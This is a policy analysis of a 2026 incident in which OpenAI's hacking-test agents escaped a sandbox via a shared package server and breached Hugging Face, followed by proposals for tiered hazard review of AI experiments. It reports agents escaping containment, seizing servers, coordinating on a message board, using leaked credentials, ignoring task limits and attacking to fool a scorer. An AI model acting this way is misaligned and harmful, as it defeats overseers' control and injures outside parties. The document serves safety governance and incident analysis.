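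These duties can be compatible with the research exclusion if the company eventually releases the model. The company then has to answer for risks that arose during development, even though nobody regulated the individual experiments at the time. If the model stays in the laboratory, the duties may never apply. The Next Web makes this argument about the July intrusion. It says the duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI says the main driver of the intrusion was an internal research model that was never placed on the market. The article includes no reply from the AI Office.

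The AI Office could still argue that the company had to report the incident if the research model came from the same pretraining run as a product already on sale. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, and count the provider's later work on it as part of the same model. The Office could therefore claim that the research model was a version of that product. This argument would be much harder to make about a model from a fresh pretraining run. If a released model also took part in the attack, the company would have a weaker case for not reporting it, whatever the status of the research model.

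Even a report to the AI Office might not tell the public much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU requires developers to disclose directly to regulators, while California has them publish their reports. In the United States, state officials have used their existing investigative powers since July. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Those demands could reveal who approved the test and what they knew, which none of these AI laws required OpenAI to publish.

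## The OpenAI tests that reached Hugging Face: who decided what, and when

OpenAI has since voluntarily published much of what happened. It released a technical report on the July break-in on 26 August 2026, the same day METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research. Between late May and 7 July, OpenAI's staff had three chances to stop and rethink the work, but each time it continued or resumed within days. Neither OpenAI nor METR has said who approved the tests, or whether anyone reviewed their hazards first.

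### A routine test

The tests came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks based on real flaws in popular software. Each task gives a model a known flaw, which it must turn into a working attack on a practice copy of the program. If the attack succeeds, the model can read a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and submit it as proof. University researchers created ExploitGym, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped run it on their models, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). OpenAI calls its July work "routine testing".

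OpenAI was testing the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that it never intended to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents (copies of a model that work on their own with tools). METR estimated that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model and the rest on Sol.

OpenAI turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests because the filters would have distorted the score. The tests also ran without the standing instructions OpenAI gives its products to stay within bounds, and without the second model that checks risky actions in its coding product. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Adding ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software could cut that rate more than 100-fold. A hazard review would have examined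 whether the tests had to run without those safeguards as well as without the filters.

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They could install software from Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI's research network that could reach the internet. Agents in different sandboxes shared this server, and until July many of them shared the same login. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this setup "a highly isolated environment".

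A reviewer would have asked what that server could reach and what would happen if a model took control of it. There was reason to ask both questions before the test, because it was meant to measure how well the models could break into software.

### Late May: a team sees agents online

The first signs came from training. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get out through Artifactory and failed, but it left a file on the server. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet.

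OpenAI reconstructed most of this after July, but around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with some internet access that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI hasn't said which team saw this, whom it told or whether it had the authority to stop a training run.

The team had evidence that a barrier had failed while OpenAI was still training new research models. One of the models from those May and June runs later drove the July attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hazard reviewers at this point would have asked whether training should continue while agents could still get past the barrier, and whether the run was rewarding agents for doing so. The second question matters more in the long run, because repairing the server doesn't undo what a model has learned. OpenAI later found that agents in one of the contributing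 runs increasingly probed their surroundings as training went on, and that some earned rewards for it.

### 27 June: the run need not stop

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

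This is the clearest decision in the published record, because the responders who made it had seen the alert and considered stopping. OpenAI says that they "advised", so it's unclear who made the final decision. It hasn't published their reasons. Perhaps hacking seemed normal to them during a hacking test. They also seem not to have found the administrator access, which OpenAI says its staff discovered on 5 July. Still, the agents were scanning OpenAI's own network, which was not the target they had been given.

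A hazard review would have settled this question before the run. If the researchers had agreed to stop the run whenever an agent touched a system outside its sandbox and assigned target, the on-call staff could have applied that rule without knowing anything about May. Instead, they had to judge an ambiguous alert about someone else's experiment two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

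### 4–7 July: repair and restart

Agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July, found that agents had taken over the server, and shut it down. Over the next two days, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, blocked the route the agents had used, and limited what they could ask the server to do. It also reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect.

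Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, the day METR says "OpenAI gave approval to restart experiments". Someone evidently had the power to refuse, but neither OpenAI nor METR has said who that was or what evidence they saw.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or grasp how significant the agents' communication was. They needed to know about the board, and at least two groups inside the company had seen it. One team saw it in late May, and responders identified it again on 27 June.

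The response dealt with the incident mainly as a server fault. But the intruder was the model under test, and researchers were about to give it more tasks of the same kind, so blocking the route and restarting was less sensible than it would have been against an outside intruder. In a hazard review, reviewers would have asked why the agents had attacked the server, whether they were likely to find another way through it, and how many agents should run at first. According to METR, the new experiments involved at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. Restarting with a small number of agents and watching them closely might have revealed that the repair was inadequate.

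Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

### 8–20 July: two companies investigate the same break-in

By that evening, agents had rebuilt the message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on it by 13 July, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them with the others. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

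OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. Nobody has suggested that the researchers knew what the earlier agents were doing. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

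Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs more than five hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

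This time OpenAI blocked ExploitGym altogether. It is now building tools to halt tests across the company, and plans to clarify who may pause work and who approves restarting it. These plans suggest that on 27 June it was not clear enough who could stop a run or how.

### Why the agents went looking for a way out

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

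Agents were also more likely to join the message board when they were allowed to reason more. OpenAI allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers get. OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they continued.

ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and METR reports their estimate as 30–40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks. OpenAI's count of 198 may be lower because its automatic scorer checked only the flag. An agent could have obtained a correct flag without using the flaw that the task specified, so some tasks counted as solved may have been impossible to solve as intended.

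A reviewer could have found the 198 tasks in advance from OpenAI's earlier results. Removing them all would have been wrong, because a test of new capabilities needs some tasks that no model has solved yet. But the reviewer could have asked for a way for agents to report a task as impossible, or a shorter limit on how long they could keep trying.

### What the outside investigators found

METR and Redwood sent three investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They disagreed with OpenAI's first account of the motive, which said that the models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. The agents expected the scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. The scorer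 made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

OpenAI's August account also describes this mistaken belief about the scorer. Because of that belief, keeping the answers out of reach would not have removed the agents' reason to break in. A hazard reviewer would also have had to consider how the agents might think OpenAI would score them.

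The task instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, then joined the attack anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Written instructions did little to restrain the agents, at least for this model under these conditions.

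The investigation provides much less information about the people involved. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, the test and the agents' behaviour. The questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the arrangement.

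METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. Most of this analysis relied on Sol, which had taken part in the attack and which METR found too charitable towards the agents. METR also acknowledges that, while drafting, it took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data. The findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but they aren't enough to determine why the on-call staff let the June run continue or who approved the restart.

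### What remains undisclosed

Whether anyone carried out a hazard review before the ExploitGym runs is still unclear. OpenAI hasn't mentioned one, but it limited its August report to technical lessons and is examining its response to such incidents separately. Calling the runs "routine" may mean that they needed no approval of their own, or that they had a standing one. The reviews OpenAI does describe came after the attack. In July, it said it would take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee once the investigation was complete.

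Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning from its employees. This is a serious omission in the account of 27 June, because the reasoning behind that day's advice matters more than the advice itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR's description of the instructions partly fills that gap.

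The New York Times reported a more damaging claim on 29 September. According to the summary reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees emailed senior executives months before the attack to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages. The employees, whom it didn't name, said that no extra security measures followed.

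If this account is right, executives knowingly accepted weak monitoring to protect a release schedule. The account doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board, because a general warning about monitoring wouldn't have told them that agents had escaped. But poor communication between teams would then explain only part of the failure.

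According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, Reuters later reported that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. The claim comes from unnamed sources, and OpenAI says it regularly checks the security of its internal tools.

Some of the people who could fill these gaps no longer work at OpenAI. The company dismissed three safety employees in October, two of whom had helped investigate the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The employees dispute this and warn that the dismissals are discouraging their former colleagues from speaking up.

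### Was it a rare confluence?

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

Only a small minority of the agents in the July experiments joined the message board, and OpenAI found only rare cases of improvised communication during training. In late July, the company said it had found nothing else as severe in its review so far.

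But the three conditions had come together before. In May, agents with tasks they couldn't complete kept trying and began leaving each other notes. In late June, during the same cyber test, agents shared methods on a message board and took over the same server. Agents doing unrelated work in May had also used other people's exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face, although OpenAI doesn't say that anyone noticed at the time. Only the serious break-in at another company was new in July.

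OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to persist and to collaborate. It also says that ensuring every task can be solved as intended is difficult when training at this scale. The three conditions were therefore not independent accidents, and when all three are common, they can coincide without much bad luck.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years before leaving, argues in an essay that the company fixes safety problems only after they emerge. Tom's Hardware summarises the essay in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. The early July repairs fit his description, since they addressed the route that agents had just used but not the reasons for the agents' behaviour. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

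The early signs look much plainer in hindsight. Nobody who read a note about a missing file in May could have been expected to foresee 700 agents attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach also relies on hindsight, because the company made it after learning what to look for. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then, responders knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over a server meant to help contain them, which was reason enough to review the experiment before running it again.

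## Deciding which experiments need review

A busy AI lab starts far more runs than any committee could examine, so it needs a few screening questions that researchers can answer before an experiment to determine whether it needs review.

### Four possible triggers

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the easiest trigger for review to apply because the company knows the figure in advance and there is little room to argue about it. But an evaluation involves no training, so a rule based on each run's training compute would have let OpenAI's July hacking tests start without review. The same rule would require review of a huge pretraining run in which the model only predicts text. That model has no tools and can't reach anything while it trains, though the company still has to protect the resulting weights from theft.

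Measured capability is a better guide to the hazard, and OpenAI's policies already rely on it. However, capability scores usually measure one copy of a model working alone. In July, about 700 agents pooled their methods and credentials, which a single agent's score would not have predicted. A lab with a capability trigger might let a thousand cooperating copies of a model run without review because the model scored just below the threshold. The same lab would require a review before a researcher could give its strongest model school algebra questions, even with no tools.

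An access trigger requires review based on what the model can reach, including tools, the internet and services shared with other work. It would flag a weak model that looks up train times on a public website but miss a helpful-only model that answers questions about pathogens in plain text, even though someone could use the transcripts to cause harm.

Researchers can also misjudge access. The July agents had no direct internet connection, so a researcher who was asked about internet access could honestly have answered "no". A better question would be what the model could reach if it took control of every server it is allowed to use.

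A rule that requires review when safeguards have been removed is easy to apply if someone has deliberately switched off a filter. But a model early in RL may have no safeguards to remove because it never learned to refuse anything, and the rule would miss it even if it had a command line and a poorly isolated sandbox. The rule would also require review when a researcher strips the refusals from a small, old model to find out why it declines harmless medical questions.

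A lab therefore needs several triggers, but it can't send every experiment that meets one to a full committee. It can instead use the triggers to decide how much review each experiment gets. US biologists have worked this way for nearly 50 years.

### Biology's tiers

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the country's biomedical research. Its Guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that scientists have joined together or made. Institutions that take NIH money for such work have to follow the Guidelines, which divide experiments into six categories.

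| Category | What must happen before work starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| III-A | The NIH director and the local biosafety committee approve it, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control |
| III-B | NIH staff set the containment conditions, and the committee approves | Cloning the gene for an extremely potent toxin, such as botulinum |
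| III-C | The committee approves, along with any other authority whose permission the law requires | Putting modified genetic material into a human volunteer |
| III-D | The committee approves | Modifying a disease-causing microbe, or growing more than 10 litres of modified culture |
| III-E | The researcher notifies the committee on starting; the committee reviews the work afterwards | Modifying microbes that don't cause disease |
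| III-F | Nothing | Handling DNA that is outside any cell or virus and can't get into one |

The categories depend on several triggers. One is the organism's risk group, which runs from 1 (not known to make healthy adults ill) to 4 (serious disease, usually with no treatment). Others are what the researcher plans to do with the organism and how much of it there will be. The 10-litre rule could be useful to AI labs, because runs are as easy to count as litres of culture.

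Before a category III-D experiment, the lead researcher signs a short registration document. It lists the source of the DNA, the inserted sequence, the organisms that will carry it, any protein they are meant to produce, and the planned containment. A similar document for AI experiments could list the model, its missing safeguards, its tools, the servers it can use, and the number of runs. A researcher could fill it in quickly, and somebody could check it later.

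An experiment that fits more than one category follows the rules for A, B or C if any of those applies. An exemption under F overrides D and E, but not A, B or C, which are stricter. This spares the committee trivial work without letting researchers use an exemption to avoid federal review.

NIH also doesn't require the director's approval for an experiment that its staff find equivalent to one the director has already approved. There must be no substantive differences between the two, and no relevant new information since the approval. OpenAI called its July tests "routine". Under a similar rule, someone would have had to compare the new run with an approved one before using that word, and a research model trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents could well have counted as a substantive difference.

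A researcher who wants to use a containment level other than the one in the Guidelines generally needs NIH approval first. Under the same rule, a researcher at an AI lab would need approval before opening a network connection halfway through an approved test, even if the change seemed minor.

The Guidelines are weakest on experiments that nobody foresaw. Category III-E includes everything that the other categories leave out, so unlisted work can begin as soon as the researcher sends notice. This rule is reasonable if experts have listed most of the dangerous experiments. AI labs don't have such a list, and each new model may do things that the previous one couldn't.

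NIH now wants to require approval before all covered work, instead of accepting notice when some of it starts. Its draft replacement for the current rules, *Request for Comment* (2026), would also cover biohazards in general instead of one technology. For lower-risk research, one committee member or a small group could approve the work on the committee's behalf, which the current rules don't allow (NIH 2026, table of changes). The full committee would be told of each such approval when it was given, and a delegated reviewer could always refer a project to the full committee.

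Under the draft, work with an emerging or novel agent would need approval from both NIH and the committee if the agent has no established risk group or recommended containment level. The draft also warns that an agent's absence from the lists doesn't make it low-risk.

I think the draft is the better model for AI. Giving notice when an experiment starts works if a mistake in the lab develops slowly, but on 8 July OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A single reviewer could approve a simple test in an hour, which would barely delay researchers and would still ensure that someone considered the test before it ran.

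The existing Guidelines remain in force for now. NIH planned to publish the final policy in autumn 2026, and the draft gives institutions six months from publication to comply.

### Who sits on a biosafety committee

Under the draft NIH biosafety policy, a committee must have at least five members with the expertise to assess the research. At least two must have no other connection with the institution, and they represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy* (2026), a summary from a research-training provider, describes the requirement for two outsiders as carried over from the current rule.

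Some kinds of work require additional expertise on the committee. An institution with laboratories at biosafety level 3 or 4, the two highest levels of containment, must appoint a biological safety officer as a voting member. The officer inspects the laboratories and investigates accidents. Research on large animals requires a member who knows how to contain them. Members can't help approve a project they work on or have a financial interest in, but they may answer the committee's questions about it.

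An AI lab could adapt most of this directly. Its safety officer would be an engineer who understands sandboxes and can inspect the one in use. The surrounding community is harder to identify, because an escaped model could reach a company on another continent. Someone from a firm that hosts other people's code or data could reasonably fill one of the outside seats.

### Pathogens: lists of agents or lists of outcomes

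The United States has separate rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. Its 2024 policy covered pathogens with enhanced potential to cause a pandemic and life-science research that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. It built on earlier policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

In May 2025, before the 2024 policy had much time to work, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order called for a new policy and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous by giving it new or stronger properties. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that no overarching federal law on laboratory biosafety carried enforceable penalties, and that federal policy generally didn't cover privately funded research.

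The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
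- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The government may still fund research that only has the potential to lead to one of these outcomes, after a review. The lead researcher first states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. If it might, the researcher and an institutional review group of at least five experts weigh its risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. A single independent body for the whole government then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases.

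All of this depends on the researcher's first answer, and a researcher who says "no" avoids a long wait. Under the policy, funding agencies examine the answers, and the independent body may randomly audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. Anyone who deliberately gives a false answer may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. An AI lab's screening form would create the same temptation to answer "no", so someone should regularly check a sample of the experiments that researchers have declared harmless.

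The rules have been slow to take effect. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions, but NIH does not appear to have published any by the end of November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps projects flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH has set its own requirements. Some of these projects have probably been on hold since mid-2025, when NIH began identifying them.

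The policy also changes what reviewers look for. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the earlier frameworks relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, whereas this one focuses on the research's potential consequences. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the flexible treatment of borderline research because no number of lists could cover everything life scientists might do. For example, a footnote in the policy includes the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Nobody has made one, so they couldn't have appeared on a list of known pathogens.

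Lists of agents do have the advantage, though, that two researchers who look up the same virus will get the same answer, and an auditor can check it years later. Judging research by its outcomes requires a forecast. For example, adapting a virus to grow in mice changes its host range but is often ordinary laboratory work, so the need for review depends largely on whether the result "could" do serious harm to society. Under the policy, research has the "potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". This excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely, though competent people will disagree about which results those are.

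ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health-preparedness agency, says that the new policy replaces "multiple, complex and subjective policies" with a single, clear standard. It is a single standard, but I doubt that it is much less subjective, since it replaces a question about the organism with a prediction about society. Wain-Hobson points out that most of the outcomes had already appeared in 2004 in the Fink Report, an American study of the misuse of biotechnology.

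An AI lab could review experiments that use models on a list of those above a computing or capability threshold, which resembles a list of pathogens. It could also use a list of outcomes, such as a run reaching somebody else's computers. Labs can use both, as US biology does in practice. NIH's draft keeps risk groups as a starting point and then requires researchers to consider what they plan to do with the organism. If an AI lab had to choose, a list of outcomes would be safer while models are changing quickly, because a list of models omits new ones until someone adds them.

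### What committee review costs

The strongest evidence on the burden of committee review comes from institutional review boards, which approve research on people. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green and colleagues, 2006) followed one low-risk study through review at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for a quick review. Ten sites gave it one, 31 required a full review, one exempted it and one rejected it as too risky.

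Most of the repeat submissions concerned the wording of consent forms. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants. The delays come from a single study, and the United States has since moved towards using one board for research at several sites, so they may not be typical today. But the disagreement between sites is hard to dismiss, because they all received the same study.

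What the boards achieve is less clear. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 studies of American boards. The studies documented inconsistent decisions and inefficient reviews, but none evaluated how effective the boards were, so they might not show whether a board had prevented many injuries or none.

There is less evidence on biosafety committees, and most of it is comments from people who work with them. A participant at Iowa State University told NIH (2026) that letting a safety officer or a few committee members approve low-risk research would reduce the burden. At another meeting, staff from institutions with small research programmes told NIH that they often struggled to find suitable committee members. Some microbiologists suggested to NIH that safety officers should have more power and autonomy. Because these comments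 come from people who chose to speak, they are useful for identifying problems but not for estimating their extent.

Some of the burden is duplication. In 2018, NIH noted that biosafety committees were reviewing documents, such as consent forms, that other bodies already checked. An AI lab could easily make the same mistake if its security, legal and safety teams each ask a researcher for the same description of a sandbox.

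Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2026), the minutes of a January meeting, records the approval of a low-risk project, at the lowest level of containment, on condition that the researcher edit the form. Some of the edits seem clerical, but the researcher also had to add two viruses to the section on viruses and state which generation of one of them the lab was using. The generation affects safety because later generations of that virus, a common tool for carrying genes into cells, have extra features that make it less likely to regain the ability to spread.

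A critic could say that a safety officer would have caught the omission in ten minutes without a meeting. Defenders of committees could reply that somebody did catch it, and that researchers fill in forms more carefully when they know colleagues will read them. If review works by discouraging careless plans, much of its benefit comes before the committee meets and won't appear in its decisions. Defenders can also argue that some inconsistency is justified because one institution may have better facilities or more experienced staff than another.

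These are fair points, but they don't explain why boards should disagree so much about one low-risk study, and one could defend almost any committee by citing unseen benefits. ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, wants to strengthen the committees, improve their training and career paths, and set clearer boundaries between what NIH requires and what local committees decide. Better-trained reviewers with clearer rules would probably disagree less often.

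NIH's draft might eventually produce better evidence. Institutions would have to publish committee minutes and incident reports, and a new national centre would collect confidential reports of near misses. Researchers could then compare accident rates under different kinds of review. AI companies could start now by recording how long each review takes, what it changes and whether anything goes wrong afterwards.

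For now, the evidence supports sending only a small share of experiments to the full committee and giving it a deadline. It doesn't support abolishing review, since nobody has shown that the committees prevent no harm. An escaped model can also harm people who never agreed to the experiment, which is worse than a lab losing a week of research time.

### An invented example: 90,000 hacking runs

Suppose an AI company wants to measure how well an unreleased model can attack computer systems. The model will attempt each of 900 tasks 100 times, for a total of 90,000 runs. The company will switch the safeguards off. The model will have a command line inside a sandbox and is not supposed to have internet access. An outside tester will do some of the runs on its own servers. Earlier, smaller tests suggest that the model is somewhat better at hacking than the company's last release.

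A lab that borrowed from NIH's current and draft rules might use four tiers:

| Tier | Approval before the run | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A released model with its safeguards on answers ordinary text questions, without tools |
| 2 | One trained reviewer | A guarded model uses tools in a standard sandbox, or a team repeats an approved experiment without important changes |
| 3 | The full committee | A capable model runs with tools and without its usual safeguards |
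| 4 | The committee and the company's leadership, with outside advice | Nobody has measured a new model's dangerous capabilities, or an unguarded model needs internet access |

This evaluation belongs in tier 3. It combines a capable model with tools and no safeguards, so if the sandbox fails, little else will restrain the model. Neither a compute trigger nor a form that asked only about intended internet access would have flagged it for review. The committee should verify that the sandbox has no internet access, especially if it relies on a shared server of the kind that failed at OpenAI.

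A large number of runs is another reason for a full review, because rare events have more chances to happen. A large volume of culture is a reason for full review in biology too. The committee might approve the first thousand runs and ask to see the results before allowing the rest.

An outside tester complicates approval because the company's committee may know little about the tester's servers. For experiments that put modified genes into people, NIH requires approval from the biosafety committee for the clinical trial site. By the same logic, the tester should review its own part of the evaluation, and the company should not release the model to the tester until that review is complete.

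Tier 4 would be excessive as long as the earlier tests are reliable and the evaluation doesn't need the internet. If the earlier tests used a much weaker checkpoint, or the model has since gone through a long RL run, the company would know too little about the model's hacking ability and should move the evaluation up a tier. It should do the same if the tester asks for an internet connection.

One approval can cover all 90,000 runs, so the committee meets once for the whole evaluation. A single reviewer could approve replacing a broken task with a similar one. The committee would have to review the experiment again if the company changed the model, connected the sandbox to another service or let agents work together, because the experiment would no longer match the one it approved.

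## Finding the hazards of a planned experiment

A committee deciding whether to approve 90,000 hacking runs needs to know what could go wrong. AI companies have mostly relied on experts to identify the hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, noted that the companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and forecasts but described no systematic way of finding hazards. Engineers in other industries have several systematic methods, four of which could help with an AI experiment.

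### Four methods

The simplest method is what-if analysis. People who know the work ask questions like "What if the network setting is wrong?" or "What if the model can't solve the task?" For each question, they write down what would happen, what protection already exists and what needs to change. This takes little preparation, so it suits an experiment that nobody has run before. However, the result depends heavily on who takes part, and the method has no step that would show a team it had missed an important question.

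A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, makes it harder to overlook a hazard. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines it as a structured and systematic examination of a planned or existing process. The team divides the process into sections and writes down what each section is meant to do. It then tests each intention against a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "as well as". If a pipe should carry cooling water at a certain rate, the team applies "no" by asking what could stop the flow, what would happen next and what would prevent it.

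Artifactory, the server that failed at OpenAI on 4 July, was meant to deliver software packages to sandboxes. The guide word "as well as" would have prompted a team to ask what else the server could carry, such as messages between agents. "More" would have prompted them to ask about heavy use, which caused the failure. But the right guide words are easy to pick afterwards, and a tired team could have gone through the same list in May and found nothing.

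Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of parts. For each part, the team writes down how it could fail, why, what effect this would have on everything else and how anyone would notice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version for AI that covers data, models, tools and people. The failures it covers include tools that time out, unclear escalation paths and weak control over changes.

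Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is good at finding parts that could fail unnoticed, such as a monitor that stops recording. It is weaker at finding hazards that arise when every part works. For example, a server that accepts files and lets others download them can become a message board.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) grew out of work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains, her insight was that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, and not with a broken part. The analysis has four steps:

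1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each instruction, they ask whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon.
4. They work out why each of these might happen. Someone may have a mistaken picture of the situation, for example, or the information they need may never reach them.

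The instruction "stop the run" is an example. OpenAI's staff didn't give it in June, gave it hours late on 19 July, and ended the early July pause too soon. Step 3 covers all three mistakes, and step 4 would have led analysts to ask whether the people in charge of restarting would hear about the message board.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) takes longer than a what-if session and needs an accurate diagram of who can give which instructions. A lab that doesn't know who can stop an experiment will struggle to draw this diagram, but it is better to discover that before the experiment starts than while it is running.

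### When the system can look for a way out

An AI agent may try different approaches until one works, which equipment in a chemical plant doesn't do. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that conventional software doesn't normally change its strategy during a test to get a better score. An agent can plan again, try another tool or delegate part of the work, and testers often give it a goal without prescribing how to reach it. An evaluation can therefore turn into a search for any route to the goal, including routes outside the sandbox.

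This causes trouble for all four methods. In a what-if session, the team has to think of a route before the model finds it. An FMEA team that studies one failure at a time may dismiss two small faults that an agent could use together. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against HAZOP partly because it assumes each section of a process has a clear purpose and doesn't allow for something working against that purpose. STPA works better here because analysts can include the agent in the diagram as something that acts and gives instructions, but they still have to imagine what it might do.

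I think reviewers should spend less time predicting which routes the model might take and more time on the conditions that must hold whichever route it tries. Lu observes that a rule blocking the public internet works even if nobody understands how the agent plans to complete its task. Checking whether an agent has crossed a boundary is often easier than solving the problem it is working on, though Lu cautions that this isn't true of every safety condition.

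The screening question "What could the model reach if it controlled every server it is allowed to use?" works the same way. At OpenAI, it would have led reviewers to Artifactory even if nobody had predicted the flaw that the agents exploited.

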